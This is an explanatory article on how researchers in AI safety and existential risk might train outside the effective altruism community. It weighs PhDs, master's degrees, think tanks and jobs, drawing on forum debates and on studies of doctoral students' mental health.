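# Training for AI and existential-risk research outside effective altruism: degrees, bootcamps and think tanks

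## What outside training is and why it was proposed

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to find the ways of doing the most good and act on them. Many have come to think that the best thing to work on is existential risk, meaning any risk that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Common examples are engineered pandemics, nuclear war and advanced artificial intelligence. AI safety researchers study how to keep such AI from doing great harm. EA donors and organisations were early funders and employers of these researchers.

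A newcomer can learn the work inside or outside the EA community. In-house training means learning through a fellowship, a job at an EA research organisation, mentorship from such an organisation's staff, or independent research posted on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. A fellowship is a selective, paid programme of weeks or months in which a junior person does a project under a mentor. Outside training means learning at an institution that EA does not run, such as a university, company, think tank, government department or ordinary nonprofit. It can be a degree, a short course, an internship, a research assistant's post or a job.

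Michael Aird, who posts on the forum as MichaelA and wrote the fullest case for outside training, learned mostly within EA. In *Improving the EA-aligned research pipeline* (2021), the introduction to his series on the subject, he estimated that he had done about six months of full-time academic research, which produced one paper, and about eleven months of research at EA organisations. He had worked for two years before his first EA job, and had also applied for jobs outside EA, with less success. Jason Matheny worked mostly in government. He directed IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, and then became founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. In *The career and the community*, Richard Ngo (2019) said he was excited about CSET largely because Matheny and his team had networks, credentials and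 detailed knowledge of American politics.

EA training and outside training overlap. Aird's example of a prestigious EA option was a doctorate done through the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford. The institute was close to EA, but the university awarded the degree.

### Money, applicants and too few places

The proposal came out of a complaint about how EA produced its researchers. Aird's *What's wrong with the EA-aligned research pipeline?* (2021) described a movement with many open questions, funders willing to pay for answers and many people who wanted to do the research. But the funders would pay only for people they trusted to do the work well without much training or checking, and they could not find enough of them. The few senior researchers who might have trained or managed the others had little time, and Aird thought that even the few existing training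 programmes took up more of it than was ideal.

Rethink Priorities, an EA research organisation, had about 665 applications for about 10 places on a summer internship. It turned down many promising-looking applicants at the second stage. Aird reported that at the third stage it turned down some people whom it was fairly confident it would have been happy to hire with somewhat more funding and management capacity. The funding limit means that money held by willing donors did not always reach the organisation that had the applicants.

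Aird thought that effort and talent were being wasted. People with no particular talent for research went on applying and preparing for years because they had no good way of finding out whether they were suited to it, while others who would have done well never applied or gave up. Some tried research on their own, but often began late, picked a minor question, or wrote with no clear reader in mind. A few did impressive work and still found that the organisation they had impressed could not afford or manage another employee.

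Davis_Kingsley (2021) raised a similar worry in another forum post, *How to Train Better EAs?*, comparing the training of American special forces with the much less thorough preparation of people working on causes he thought more important. Someone replied that EA relied on intense selection instead, so the people who got jobs had mostly taught themselves the necessary discipline already.

The evidence for this picture has limits. Aird said a weakness of his series was that he had not interviewed or surveyed the people concerned, and commenters disputed whether the constraint was a shortage of vetting, the work of finding out who is good enough to hire or fund. The internship figure comes from one organisation in one year, and someone who applies to ten programmes is counted in the figures for all ten. Still, whatever the cause, an employer that turns away people it would like to hire has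 too few places for them.

### Ngo's argument for starting elsewhere

Ngo had made much of the case two years earlier. Advisers at 80,000 Hours, an EA careers organisation, had been telling people that the movement lacked certain specific skills. Ngo thought this understated the importance of everything else that makes a person effective. He preferred to talk about career capital, which includes networks, reputation and savings as well as skills. He argued that most people in EA should spend the first few years of their careers building career capital and not worry much about doing good directly.

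Ngo argued that if a person's early work is worth far less than their later work, little is lost by spending a few years away from EA's causes, and better preparation helps for decades. His guess, which he called "very uninformed", was that a new graduate takes between six months and two years to become a net benefit to an employer, after subtracting the salary and the supervisor's time. He thought an employer outside EA might as well provide that salary and supervision, and that the best mentors for most skills worked outside EA anyway. For research, his ideal was a PhD under a professor who cared about supervising and did it well. He thought the topic mattered less than one might suppose, because he expected a PhD to teach a person how to do research in a field more than to make them an expert on one topic.

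He also thought outside training would help EA employers. Past work is among the better guides to future work, so applicants with a track record are easier to judge, and experienced recruits need less of senior colleagues' time. He thought some people would do so well outside EA that they should stay there, such as a senior executive at the World Bank, who could do things for the world that no junior researcher could.

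Ngo also saw advantages in starting inside EA. Graduates learn exactly the skills the work requires, find out sooner if they have picked the wrong ones, and have colleagues who share their aims. He thought graduates already faced strong social pressure to start there, because the people who gave out money and advice worked at EA organisations and young people wanted to join them.

A member of 80,000 Hours' staff replied that Ngo overvalued general-purpose prestige. She compared jobs by asking which would leave a person further along in a priority field after five or ten years, and in her experience it was usually the one closer to the field. At a leading think tank, for instance, a person gains nearly as much prestige as in management consulting and learns far more about whether policy work suits them. Ngo agreed about think tanks but said that such jobs are few and new graduates rarely get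 them, so most people face a harder choice between a broad job and a relevant one. His point applies to every kind of outside training, since the most attractive options are often the hardest to get into.

### The career that ends in EA

By the spring of 2021 the mood among rejected applicants had soured, and another forum contributor used an idea from corporate finance to explain the rejections. A firm that can earn 10 per cent in the stock market will refuse a project expected to return 9, even if it has cash in the bank. An EA funder likewise needs a minimum standard and will turn down proposals below it, even when it has unspent money. The contributor argued that rejection is therefore weak evidence of a person's potential, because a funder who does not know the applicant has to treat them as a risk.

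The contributor therefore advised people to leave EA, spend as long as fifteen years becoming experts, and return for the later part of their careers. The contributor acknowledged that if a university or company pays for someone's early training and that person later works on EA's problems, EA has in effect used that institution's money and mentorship.

Aird objected to this as general advice. He thought some people were ready for EA jobs but were too quick to conclude that they were not after four rejections. Others would do better to spend their whole career elsewhere, and the promise of an eventual return could keep them focused on EA jobs that did not suit them. Another commenter urged people to keep applying, because EA employers benefited from having strong applicants and luck partly determined which good candidates were chosen. In the same thread, Aird posted a draft passage on outside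 training. After a conversation about how to do such training well, he decided that the topic deserved a separate post.

### Aird's case, for and against

In late May 2021 Aird, the leading advocate of outside training, listed 19 ways to improve the supply of EA researchers, in what he called very roughly descending order of importance, tractability and neglectedness. Better use of outside training came fifth, after more and better EA research organisations, more EA training programmes, more grantmaking capacity, and the expansion of Effective Thesis, a service that coaches students who are choosing research topics. He meant outside training to work alongside EA's own organisations and programmes. He had no systematic data on any of the 19 and warned that it was hard to say how much anyone should trust the order.

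Aird made the full argument in September 2021, in *Improving EAs' use of non-EA options for research training, credentials, testing fit*. He claimed four advantages and described a drawback of the same kind for nearly all of them.

Aird first noted that universities, think tanks and governments have had far longer than EA to learn how to train people, and that many have more money to spend. There are also far more of them. Even if the average outside option were no better than the average EA one, the best of several thousand would very likely be better than the best of a few dozen. Aird observed that the top professors in a field are rarely members of EA, though their teaching helps only the students they accept. But a student may not find a supervisor for the questions EA cares about most, because few academics are experts on them and papers on them are harder to publish in leading journals.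 Outside institutions may also neglect habits that EA researchers value, such as putting probabilities on their beliefs and showing readers how they reached a conclusion. Aird did not claim to know which kind of training was better on average. He thought it more useful to ask which was better for a given person with a given plan.

His second advantage was testing fit, which means trying a kind of work to learn whether one is good at it and wants to continue. His only point in favour of outside options here was that they would be the better test for some later roles. The drawback he saw was that a doctoral student often has to choose a narrow subject at the start and stay with it for several years, and an unfinished PhD is worth much less to an employer than a completed one. Someone who leaves a doctorate after a year or two has therefore given up a lot of time to learn whether the work suits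 them.

Aird used "credentials" to mean any credible signal of ability, including a degree, a publication or a strong letter of reference. Credentials from outside EA are often better known, which helps most with employers and funders outside EA. They may help less within EA. Aird believed that at least some people hiring for EA research roles would learn more about a candidate from a good piece of research written in the style of a blog post than from a finished PhD, unless the PhD was especially relevant.

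Outside training most directly addresses the complaint about the pipeline by saving EA's own resources. Senior EA researchers do not need to train the people whom universities train, and if a university judges people well, hirers and grantmakers may also have less checking to do. Aird listed no drawback corresponding to this advantage. His remaining worry was value drift, the chance that people who spend years outside EA will come to care about other things.

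Aird wrote that he had little first-hand experience of doctoral programmes, think tanks or government, and had filled the gap with conversations and some light reading. In a footnote he added that there might be research "bootcamps", like the short intensive courses that teach programming, but that he did not know whether any existed. The post is best read as a set of plausible considerations, most of which nobody had measured. Aird had suggested starting with people who had gone through EA programmes, joined EA organisations or done a PhD under a supervisor outside EA, and comparing what each group had done since with what similar people had done without any of these experiences. He expected cause and effect to be hard to separate even then.

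### What he wanted done

Aird proposed four kinds of action. The one that needed the fewest resources was to tell people about outside options and encourage their use. His own post and some 80,000 Hours career reviews already did this.

"Do a PhD" is poor advice without the name of a good supervisor, so Aird wanted someone to compile a list of academics who either worked on high-priority topics or would let a student do so. He thought a survey of EA members who had been through academia could produce a useful first version in a few days' work. He advised against making the list fully public and wanted it to include notes on how good each academic was as a researcher and teacher.

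Open Philanthropy, as the largest EA grantmaker was then called, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes smaller grants, already supported graduate students. Aird suggested that they also pay for people to work under excellent researchers at prestigious think tanks. A commenter who knew American think tanks strongly supported the idea, but thought Aird had overestimated how freely their researchers can choose topics and how willing the think tanks would be to let a funder choose them.

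The slowest option was to build up academic fields outside the movement and change their norms and incentives until more universities and institutes offered the training that EA's recruits needed.

### The 2024 restatement, and the in-house side since 2021

Three years later, ElliotT (2024) gave similar advice to new graduates in *Maybe let the non-EA world train you*, but said much less about the supply of research. EA jobs were still very hard to get, he wrote, and some drew hundreds of good applications. Graduates who got one might land in a very young organisation with inexperienced managers and uncertain funding. He also thought that a graduate could now fall into a trap that did not exist in 2017, staying just about solvent year after year on a short grant and some contract work, with no manager and no steady growth in responsibility. Back then, the same person would have run out of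 money and taken an ordinary job, which might have served them better.

His evidence was his own history. After two and a half years of piecemeal work, much of it as a part-time research assistant in psychology, he reached a three-week trial at one EA organisation and a probationary period at another, but got neither job. He put this down partly to not understanding what his managers wanted from him. He then spent three years at an animal charity that he described as not particularly focused on impact. His manager there was unengaged, but he learned to plan projects, run meetings, hire and delegate, and he later received offers from EA organisations. This is one case, told by someone for whom things worked out, and the skills he gained are general office skills. It supports the claim that a stable job teaches things a run of rejections does not, but it provides almost no evidence about whether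 outside institutions make better researchers.

Readers who had worked in government disagreed sharply about working there. One had seen capable people lose their ambition, while another praised the British civil service for its training, feedback and early chance to manage people. Several concluded that government jobs vary enormously.

Meanwhile, training within the EA community had grown and become more specialised, especially in AI safety. Aird had written of a handful of programmes in 2021. A later forum post, *AI Safety's Talent Pipeline is Over-optimised for Researchers*, argues that most of the field's routes for new talent lead into research and neglect the other staff the field needs. It adds that this gives research higher status, which reinforces the imbalance. Someone choosing between a university and the EA community today therefore has more EA research training to compare with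 a degree than Aird's readers had.

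## How a PhD trains a researcher, and where it fails

A PhD is the longest and best-known form of training outside effective altruism. The student does original research under an academic adviser for several years and finishes with a thesis. Aird wrote about doctorates mostly from second-hand knowledge. Some of the people who have argued about them since had completed one or left one partway through.

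The fullest case for doing a PhD is *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* (2024), by Gleave, Ortega and McGowan. The opinions are mainly those of Adam Gleave, who founded the AI safety organisation FAR.AI. His co-authors wrote the first draft from conversations with him. Gleave enjoyed his PhD, and people in AI safety were often surprised that he was doing one.

### How students learn to judge ideas

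Gleave recommends a PhD to people who want to become research leads, a term he adapted from the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, but he does not think most people in AI safety should do one. A research lead generates and selects research ideas and decides how to respond to results, while a research contributor carries out other people's ideas. Leads must know the field and be at least competent programmers or mathematicians, but their distinguishing skill is thinking of new ideas and telling which ones deserve months of work. Gleave considers research leads one of the main shortages in AI safety.

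He thinks people learn this only by working on many projects and seeing which ideas fail. That is slow, because testing a single idea can easily take six months. An experienced mentor, however, should be able to tell at once how promising an idea is and explain why. Over five years, a student who brings an idea to a weekly meeting could get more than two hundred verdicts, compared with about ten results from finished six-month projects alone.

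An adviser's verdict on an idea is still only a prediction of how the project will turn out. The student learns to judge ideas as the adviser does, mistakes included, and the main check on both of them is how the finished projects turn out. Gleave tells students to learn to predict the reactions of as many good researchers as they can, including other professors, recent graduates and able senior students. Eventually a student will notice that these people often judge research differently from the adviser, and that the student does too. Gleave treats this as a sign that the student is on the way to becoming a research lead. He thinks the choice of department matters so much because a student surrounded by mediocre researchers gains little from learning to predict them.

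He recommends that students start with execution. In the first year or two they can work on someone else's idea, even one unrelated to safety, with a junior professor or senior student who has time to go through the details with them. Meanwhile they keep a list of their own ideas and write up the best as proposals of a page or two. They ask safety researchers whether the result would help, and other AI researchers whether the project is feasible and interesting. Later they work mainly on their own ideas and try to build them into a research agenda. Many students thus start a PhD as research contributors, and the aim is for them to finish as leads.

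Gleave says students can usually count on funding for three to five years, which is long enough to try two or more risky lines of research. With a hands-off adviser, they can work on almost anything. Advisers have some reason to help, because their standing depends partly on whether their students publish well and get good jobs. Some students struggle without more structure, and many use the freedom for safe, minor work.

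*AI safety technical research career review*, a career guide, similarly advises that anyone who could get into one of the ten best machine-learning PhD programmes would be on track to become a research lead. Gleave and Shah both reviewed the guide, so it is not independent support.

One commenter on Gleave's post, who had a PhD in cognitive psychology and neuroscience, doubted that much of this training takes place. He estimated that students usually spend less than 1 per cent of their working time developing and evaluating research programmes, and that most advisers are too stressed to spend much time training anyone. The first point matters less than the second, because Gleave's mechanism needs little time, since an hour's meeting is only 2.5 per cent of a forty-hour week. But the adviser has to come to that meeting prepared to think about the student's ideas, and if most advisers don't,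 most PhDs lack the part that Gleave values.

### Compared with a job or working alone

Independent researchers have as much freedom as doctoral students but usually no mentor. Gleave thinks most people need at least an hour of mentoring every other week, and that occasional comments on a document are no substitute. Without a mentor, researchers must develop each idea until they can see for themselves whether it works. He expects this to do modest harm in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, because experiments there give quick answers, and much more harm in work that takes longer or has no clear experimental test. He also thinks working alone is bad for motivation, and that people who believe isolation does not affect them are probably fooling themselves.

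A commenter replied that mentors are less scarce than Gleave supposed. MATS, an AI safety fellowship, seemed to add good mentors every six months, so many researchers were evidently willing to give half an hour a week. Another pointed out that mentoring in a fellowship lasts a limited time, while a PhD student is mentored for years. The first commenter guessed that many mentors would happily continue afterwards, but knew of no figures. They disagreed about how long it takes to develop good judgement, and neither had evidence.

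For people who want to be research contributors, Gleave recommends an engineering job on a strong team, where they will learn more quickly than in a PhD how to build and run experiments. He does not think this is usually enough to make someone a research lead. Managers in company laboratories often set the agenda, so engineers have little chance to explore their own ideas. Nonprofit AI safety organisations often have fixed agendas too, and he thought that many of their staff were too junior to be good mentors. University research assistants also carry out other people's ideas, but professors usually design the assistants' projects to lead to a publication, and can write the strong reference that a PhD application needs.

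Several readers thought he underrated company jobs. One judged five years as a research engineer to be at least as good for learning research as most PhDs. Another had joined OpenAI without an undergraduate degree, after publishing papers with little mentoring. This commenter got direct mentorship from a manager, advice from colleagues and time to explore new directions, but warned that the case was unusual. Readers also thought that research engineers at Google DeepMind had a different and perhaps less instructive job from those at OpenAI or Anthropic. If that is right, the job title is a poor guide to how much an engineer will learn, and an applicant could learn more by asking whether anyone on the team lets engineers try their own ideas.

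Gleave suggests that future leads might work as contributors for a year or two before the PhD. They would learn engineering faster and could start the doctorate with more independence. He advises them to choose a job in which they can publish and earn a good reference, and to keep to a strict budget, because starting a PhD makes a new graduate feel richer but is a very large pay cut for someone leaving a technology company.

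He also warns against choosing between a PhD and a job by category, since the best job within reach may be far better than a typical PhD. For example, he thinks engineering work at a leading AI safety nonprofit is probably better than a doctorate in a low-ranked department where nobody works on safety.

### The objections of a student who left

*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* is an EA Forum post, probably from early 2026, by someone who began a PhD in technical AI safety in Germany and left it. The author is almost certainly Jan Wehner, since the replies to readers under the post also appear on his forum profile. According to *Jan Wehner*, his staff page at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), he was a PhD candidate at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, a German research institute, and published at the leading conferences NeurIPS and EMNLP. He later held a fellowship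 at the Centre for the Governance of AI and then joined IAPS. Given his publications, his complaints don't come from failing to get papers accepted. He called some of his complaints "hot takes" and was less sure that they applied outside Germany.

Wehner thinks a PhD can be a poor place to learn because feedback is slow. Projects take months or years, and students find out whether one worked only after finishing it. They often work alone and meet perhaps once a week with a supervisor who may not be an expert on their topic. In a company or nonprofit, they would usually see a manager more often and work in a team.

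Wehner seems to contradict Gleave because they count different things as feedback, though both are describing a weekly meeting. Gleave counts the adviser's opinion of an idea, while Wehner mostly counts publication and use, which come much later. An adviser who knows the topic well can give the early verdicts that Gleave describes, but one who supervises many students on unrelated topics may be able to do little more than ask how things are going. Wehner says that the mentor's quality matters most here, and he agrees that people develop research judgement by having ideas, seeing them fail and trying again. He adds that they would not develop it under a boss who told them what to work on.

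His objection to how academics choose problems is harder to answer. People inside an AI company hear at once about new safety problems and what evidence would persuade decision-makers. Academics have to guess, and he thinks they often invent a problem, convince themselves that it matters and work on it for years. Their first question about a project is often whether they can publish it. He thinks most academic papers have no practical effect. He makes an exception for fundamental research, which nobody expects to be used immediately.

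Gleave largely concedes the point about importance. He says a PhD is excellent training in predicting whether a project will work, but does very little to teach students whether the result would matter for safety, unless others in their department care about the same question. Other students have to learn this elsewhere, at safety workshops, in a shared office with safety researchers or on an internship. They get advice on feasibility every week but advice on importance only a few times a year. *How to do a PhD in AI Safety*, a forum post for doctoral students, mainly recommends building a personal research agenda around important problems and watching for the traps in academic incentives. This is sensible, but to follow it new students need judgement that the PhD does not teach.

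Money for computing is another limit. Training one of the most advanced models in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. Gleave told the publication that university computer science "is not structured to support that". Academics also cannot examine the inner workings of the most advanced closed models, and may have no access to unreleased ones.

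When a reader asked how much academia's limited computing power mattered, Wehner called it a "medium-sized deal". Academics can often show that an idea works on a small model, but someone with a larger budget has to like it enough to try it at full scale. Interpretability, theory, the design of tests and attempts to make models misbehave all need less computing. University laboratories can also afford small experiments on large models if they do not have to train one from scratch. Still, Wehner regularly gave up on ideas because he did not think he had the computing power to test them.

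Bhalgat (2025) made a similar distinction in *Should You Apply for a PhD in AI (2025-26)?*. He was four years into a computer vision PhD at Oxford and had also worked in industrial research. He advised people to skip the PhD if progress in their area depended mainly on scale, as in video generation, and to consider one for theory, evaluation, interpretability or work with fields such as medicine. Because a large new model may solve a student's problem or make it irrelevant halfway through the degree, he recommended choosing problems that will still matter several years later, such as evaluation and safety. By this reasoning, much AI safety research is still suited to universities, though his own experience was in another part of AI.

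Wehner also dislikes the length of a PhD, which he puts at three to seven years depending on the country, and he thinks more students should quit. Before starting his own, he promised himself he would reconsider at a set point. When it came, he was unhappy and unproductive and no longer believed his work would have an effect, so he left, which he thought turned out very well. The PhD worked as a test of fit for him, but a slow one. He recommends trying an internship, a fellowship or a job first, so that the result can inform the decision to start one.

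He still thinks a PhD can be the best choice for someone who has tried and failed to get a job in AI safety, or who needs a visa and several years of stable employment. He also points out that a job at an AI safety organisation would usually have gone to another safety-minded person, whereas a doctoral place might have gone to someone with no interest in safety. One commenter went further and said that anyone who wants to do research should do a PhD if they can get one. The commenter called it the easiest source of research funding for people without a doctorate, and added that students can attend fellowships and other training at the same time. But they agreed that many applicants only want to stay in a university, and recommended trying an ordinary job first to find out whether that is the reason.

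Gleave's and Wehner's positions are close. Gleave would make the PhD the default for people who want to become research leads and have no exceptional alternative, while Wehner would have them look hard for an alternative first. The choice also depends on how much time there is to train if AI advances quickly, since Gleave estimates that becoming a lead typically takes about five years.

### The effect of training and the effect of admission

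In the harshest reply to Gleave's post, a commenter argued that many PhDs make people worse at research. The commenter wrote that students learn bad methods and bad ways of drawing conclusions, and sometimes have an incentive to commit fraud. They also learn to write to sound clever rather than to explain, and to treat ideas as property. The commenter thought "almost any other job" would be better preparation if the only adviser available does not do clear, honest work.

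Gleave accepted much of this. He said that some laboratories do put publication above everything else or ignore fraud, and that applicants should read an adviser's work closely and ask current students difficult questions. But he disagreed that almost any other job would be better, because a PhD teaches some useful habits even under a mediocre adviser. Students learn to compare a new method with a baseline, a simple or standard method that it ought to beat. They also learn to repeat an experiment with different random starting points, in case the first result was luck, and to report confidence intervals, which show how uncertain a measurement is. Gleave said these habits were remarkably often missing from AI safety research by people who had neither done a PhD nor worked closely with an experienced researcher.

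Both of them could be right, since a paper can have a proper baseline and careful statistics and still be hard to read or exaggerate what the experiment showed. Gleave's claim is so far the impression of an experienced reader, but it is the easier one to test. Someone could count how many of a few hundred AI safety papers report repeated runs, then compare authors with and without doctoral training.

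Even if there were a clear difference, its cause would be uncertain. Gleave said he had seen many people study under flawed advisers, and that most of them still became fine researchers. He partly credited their classes, fellow students, senior colleagues and paper reviewers. He also acknowledged that admissions might explain much of this success. Departments choose people who are already promising, some of whom would have done well anywhere.

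In machine learning, admission is a strict filter. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, a forum post from late 2024 by a junior AI safety researcher, warns that applicants may struggle to get into a good programme without visible evidence of research ability and strong references from established researchers who have supervised them. Successful applicants have therefore often done research already. Some students then leave during the degree, which acts as a second filter. Comparing people with and without PhDs therefore means comparing a group that has passed both filters with one that mostly has not.

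Arguments from famous examples have the same problem. Gleave observed that most research leads in company laboratories seem to have PhDs. Wehner answered that the heads of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degree. Wehner's examples show that the degree is not necessary. Gleave's observation is harder to interpret because nobody knows how many people with and without PhDs tried to become leads. If most of those who tried had a PhD, most of those who succeeded would have one too, even if the degree had taught them nothing.

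A better study would compare applicants a department only just accepted with those it only just rejected. The two groups would be about equally able at the start, so a later difference in their research would be easier to attribute to the PhD. The result would still be an average across advisers, whereas Gleave's argument is about the effect of a good one. Only the effect of training matters to a student deciding whether to do a PhD, because they will have the same talent wherever they go, but an employer can use the degree as a sign of ability even if the department selected able students without improving them.

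### Mental health

Some people decide against a PhD for reasons other than the quality of the training. A commenter told Gleave that almost everyone he knew who had decided against one had done so for personal reasons or because AI was moving fast. PhDs seemed depressing, badly paid and long. Gleave replied that he had enjoyed his own, and that many of the complaints apply to any route to becoming a research lead, because trying to create something new with little feedback is draining.

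Most of the evidence comes from surveys, and the figures are high:

- Friedrich, Bareis and colleagues (2023), in *How is your thesis going?*, questioned 589 doctoral students at a German university, and a third scored above the cut-off for depression.
- *Mental Health Among Spanish Doctoral Students* covers 1,265 students at a large university in Barcelona, of whom 46.5 per cent were over the cut-off for depression and 40.6 per cent over the one for anxiety. Scores were highest in the arts and humanities.
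- Preliminary results in *Investigating PhD students’ wellbeing and mental health*, from 352 students at the University of Pavia in Italy, put the share with a mood disorder in the previous year at 18.5 per cent and the share with an anxiety disorder at 25 per cent.
- A global survey by Evans and others, which *Research disruption during PhD studies and its impact on mental health* cites, found moderate to severe depression in 39 per cent.

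These percentages are the share of students who scored above a cut-off on a questionnaire, which is not the same as a diagnosis. At Pavia only 36.3 per cent of the students replied, and struggling students may be more or less likely than others to answer a survey about mental health. A survey taken at one moment also can't show whether the PhD made students ill, since some may have been unwell before they started.

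*The impact of PhD studies on mental health* (Bergvall, Fernström and colleagues, 2025) deals with the last problem by using Swedish national medical records to examine psychiatric prescriptions for every doctoral student in the country. The records run from 2005 to 2017 (Lund University, *PhD studies may trigger mental health problems*) and cover more than 20,000 students (University of Gothenburg, *Sharp Increase in Psychiatric Medication Among PhD Students*). This let the researchers follow the same people from before the PhD into its later years, and compare them with similar people who had stopped at a master's degree.

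Before starting their PhDs, future doctoral students used psychiatric medication at about the same rate as the master's graduates. This is evidence against the idea that PhDs simply attract people who are already unwell. Use rose after they started and kept rising. In the 2024 working paper, Bergvall and colleagues estimated that by the fifth year it was 40 per cent higher than before the PhD. It fell noticeably after the fifth year, and PhDs in their data lasted five years on average.

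The 40 per cent is an increase on the students' earlier rate, so if ten students in a hundred had been taking medication before (an illustrative figure), fourteen would be taking it by the fifth year. According to an abstract of the working paper, *The Impact of PhD Studies on Mental Health*, doctoral students used more medication than comparable master's graduates but less than a matched sample of the general population. Prescriptions are an imperfect measure, since they miss people who never see a doctor and may rise when people become more willing to ask for help. But medication use rose after students started the PhD and fell around the usual end of the degree, which is hard to explain unless the PhD itself plays some part.

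Keloharju, Knupfer and colleagues (2024) also used Swedish records in *PhD studies hurt mental health but less than previously feared*, adding specialist visits and hospital stays. They argue that earlier surveys often used small, mixed samples without a suitable comparison group, and that such surveys tend to overstate how common mental illness is. Both studies point to real harm, but less than the surveys suggest. Because both use Swedish records, they are weaker evidence about American or British departments.

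Neither comparison quite matches the choice facing someone entering AI safety. The Swedish master's graduates presumably did all sorts of work, many in ordinary jobs with a manager and regular hours. Gleave has the impression that independent researchers, and staff at some AI safety nonprofits, may do as badly as doctoral students. If so, turning down a PhD to do independent research may not reduce the risk at all, while taking a structured job may reduce it a lot. He advises people who know they are at high risk to choose their programme and adviser with particular care and to think seriously about alternatives.

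### Finding a supervisor and the money

Aird had wanted someone to compile a list of suitable academics, and by late 2024 something similar existed. A reader of *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* recommended a database from Arkose, an AI safety organisation, in which students could search for professors with PhD openings. Students can use a list to find out who has openings, but they can't learn much from it about what those professors are like to work for. Gleave advises applicants to find out how good the adviser is as a researcher and as a mentor, how interested they are in AI safety, and how much choice of project they allow. He and Wehner both recommend asking the adviser's students about the mentoring. Wehner would include former students, who have less to lose by being frank.

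When another reader asked under the same post which universities were best, someone recommended finding a suitable adviser first. They added that the University of California, Berkeley had historically had the most people working on existential safety, and that Boston and Toronto were also strong. Suitable advisers may be getting scarcer, however. One commenter on Gleave's post said that many academics willing to supervise AI safety students were leaving for companies.

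Applicants also need to know who decides on admission. Readers of *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* say that many computer science departments admit students before they choose an adviser. In Britain, when a professor's research grant pays for the place, the decision is almost entirely the professor's. Britain's Centres for Doctoral Training, publicly funded programmes that admit students in groups, have their own criteria and may give more weight to grades. A reader listed five of these centres in AI, two at Oxford and one each at Edinburgh, Bristol and King's College London, and put the acceptance rate at about 10 per cent. UK Research and Innovation, the government body that funds such places, was renaming the centres Doctoral Focal Awards and its Doctoral Training Partnerships Doctoral Landscape Awards. The renaming changes the terms applicants should search for but doesn't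 indicate a change in the number of places.

That post argued that many junior people should apply even if they were unsure they wanted a PhD. Applications are due in December for a place the following autumn, so applicants have most of a year to see what else turns up. Applying takes between a few days and a few weeks of work, plus a fee of around $80 for each programme. References take the longest to arrange. One reader who saw the post with two weeks to go thought it was too late, but was persuaded to apply when others said they had managed it in that time.

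In the same post, the researcher says not to do a PhD without funding. A funded PhD is much more stable than a series of short grants, and the researcher reported that such grants for individuals had become significantly harder to get. EA grantmakers also supported graduate study, so some students did not have to depend on a department for money. A reader added that an American degree is one of the easier routes to long-term permission to work in the United States, and far cheaper than most others if someone else pays for it.

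The source of a student's funding affects how much they learn about choosing problems. A professor with a grant for a particular project may hire a student to carry it out, and Wehner warns that this removes the main attraction of a PhD. On Gleave's account, it also removes much of the training, because the student is now a research contributor with a lower salary. A scholarship awarded to the student leaves more room to choose, if the adviser agrees. An applicant with two offers should ask what each funder expects before comparing the universities' reputations.

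The same researcher saw no reason to stay in a PhD if it was going badly or a much better opportunity came up, but warned that leaving early may upset the adviser and make things harder for the next safety-minded applicant. A student who leaves loses most of the value of the credential but keeps whatever skills they have gained, so someone who came mainly to learn research loses less than someone who came for the title.

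### Biology and economics

Gleave's reasoning applies somewhat differently to other existential risks. In biology, getting a publishable result can take an entire six-year PhD, as Transformer notes, so good early advice about which experiment to run can save even more time than it does in AI. Biologists who work on pandemics may also need laboratory skills, which are hard to learn without a laboratory and someone to teach them, so independent research is a weaker alternative for them. Economists seldom need the computing power that academics lack for work on the most advanced AI models. In *Should I do an economics PhD (or masters)*, the economist David Reinstein recalls that people at a 2022 EA conference in Boston most often asked him whether to do one and how to prepare for a job at an EA organisation. Most of them were undergraduates, who would have to weigh several more years of study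 against a job they had not yet tried.

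## What a master's degree adds

A master's degree usually takes one or two years, and many students pay for it themselves. It can teach someone a new field, give them a first supervised research project, or satisfy an employer or university that requires the qualification. How much each benefit matters depends on the work the student wants to do afterwards.

The qualification itself matters least in technical AI safety, where many engineering jobs require no graduate degree. A mathematician or physicist may need a year to learn machine learning properly, while a computer scientist who already knows it would mainly want the research project. In policy, employers often expect a graduate degree, and research experience matters less. People moving into biosecurity or nuclear risk mostly need to learn a new field. For example, a biologist may need to learn how governments make decisions, and a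 political scientist may need to learn about pathogens or reactors.

### Eleven months of machine learning at Cambridge

Cambridge's MPhil in Machine Learning and Machine Intelligence is an 11-month full-time course. According to the university's *Indicative Course Structure*, every student takes modules in machine learning, deep learning and ethics, and specialises in one of five areas, such as computer vision. The options include reinforcement learning and large language models, but no module has AI safety in its title. Students begin their research project at the end of the second term, in March, which leaves about five months for the research and the dissertation.

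The University of Cambridge says the course prepares students for leading jobs in industry and for a PhD, and teaches them to define and carry out a research project. Someone new to machine learning could get a lot from it. But at Gleave's rate of about six months per idea, most students will finish one project at best, so they get some practice in doing research but very little in choosing between ideas.

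The University of Cambridge's *Dissertation Highlights by Track* lists 14 past projects, two of them labelled as papers. The topics include data compression and ten-finger typing on a virtual keyboard. None of the titles mentions safety, so a student who wants a safety project should ask before applying whether anyone would supervise it.

For students starting in October 2025, the University of Cambridge estimated a fee of £18,300 and living costs of £17,417, or £35,717 in total. The fee appears to be the rate for British students, and overseas students usually pay much more. Applications for October 2027 close on 8 December 2026.

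The University of Cambridge's *Meet Former Students* profiles a few graduates but gives no figures for how many go on to PhDs, companies or safety research. Applicants therefore can't tell from published data how often the course leads to the career they want.

### The master's as a step towards a PhD

In the United States, students usually choose between a master's and a PhD. 80,000 Hours' *US policy master's degrees* explains that an American PhD takes five or six years and normally begins with a year or two of courses equivalent to a master's. The guide strongly advises people who want an American PhD not to do a master's first. Universities in Britain and the rest of Europe may require a master's before a PhD. GabeM's *ML Safety Research Advice* puts European PhDs at about three to four years and American ones at four to six, so a one-year master's followed by a European PhD takes about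 as long as an American PhD alone. The main difference is that the student often pays for the master's year, while an American department usually pays its PhD students from the start.

GabeM also mentions "mastering out", which means joining a PhD programme and leaving early with a master's degree. This can be much cheaper than paying for a master's. It is a reasonable fallback for someone who finds that a PhD doesn't suit them, but a student who plans it from the start takes a place and an adviser's time that the department meant for someone who would finish the PhD.

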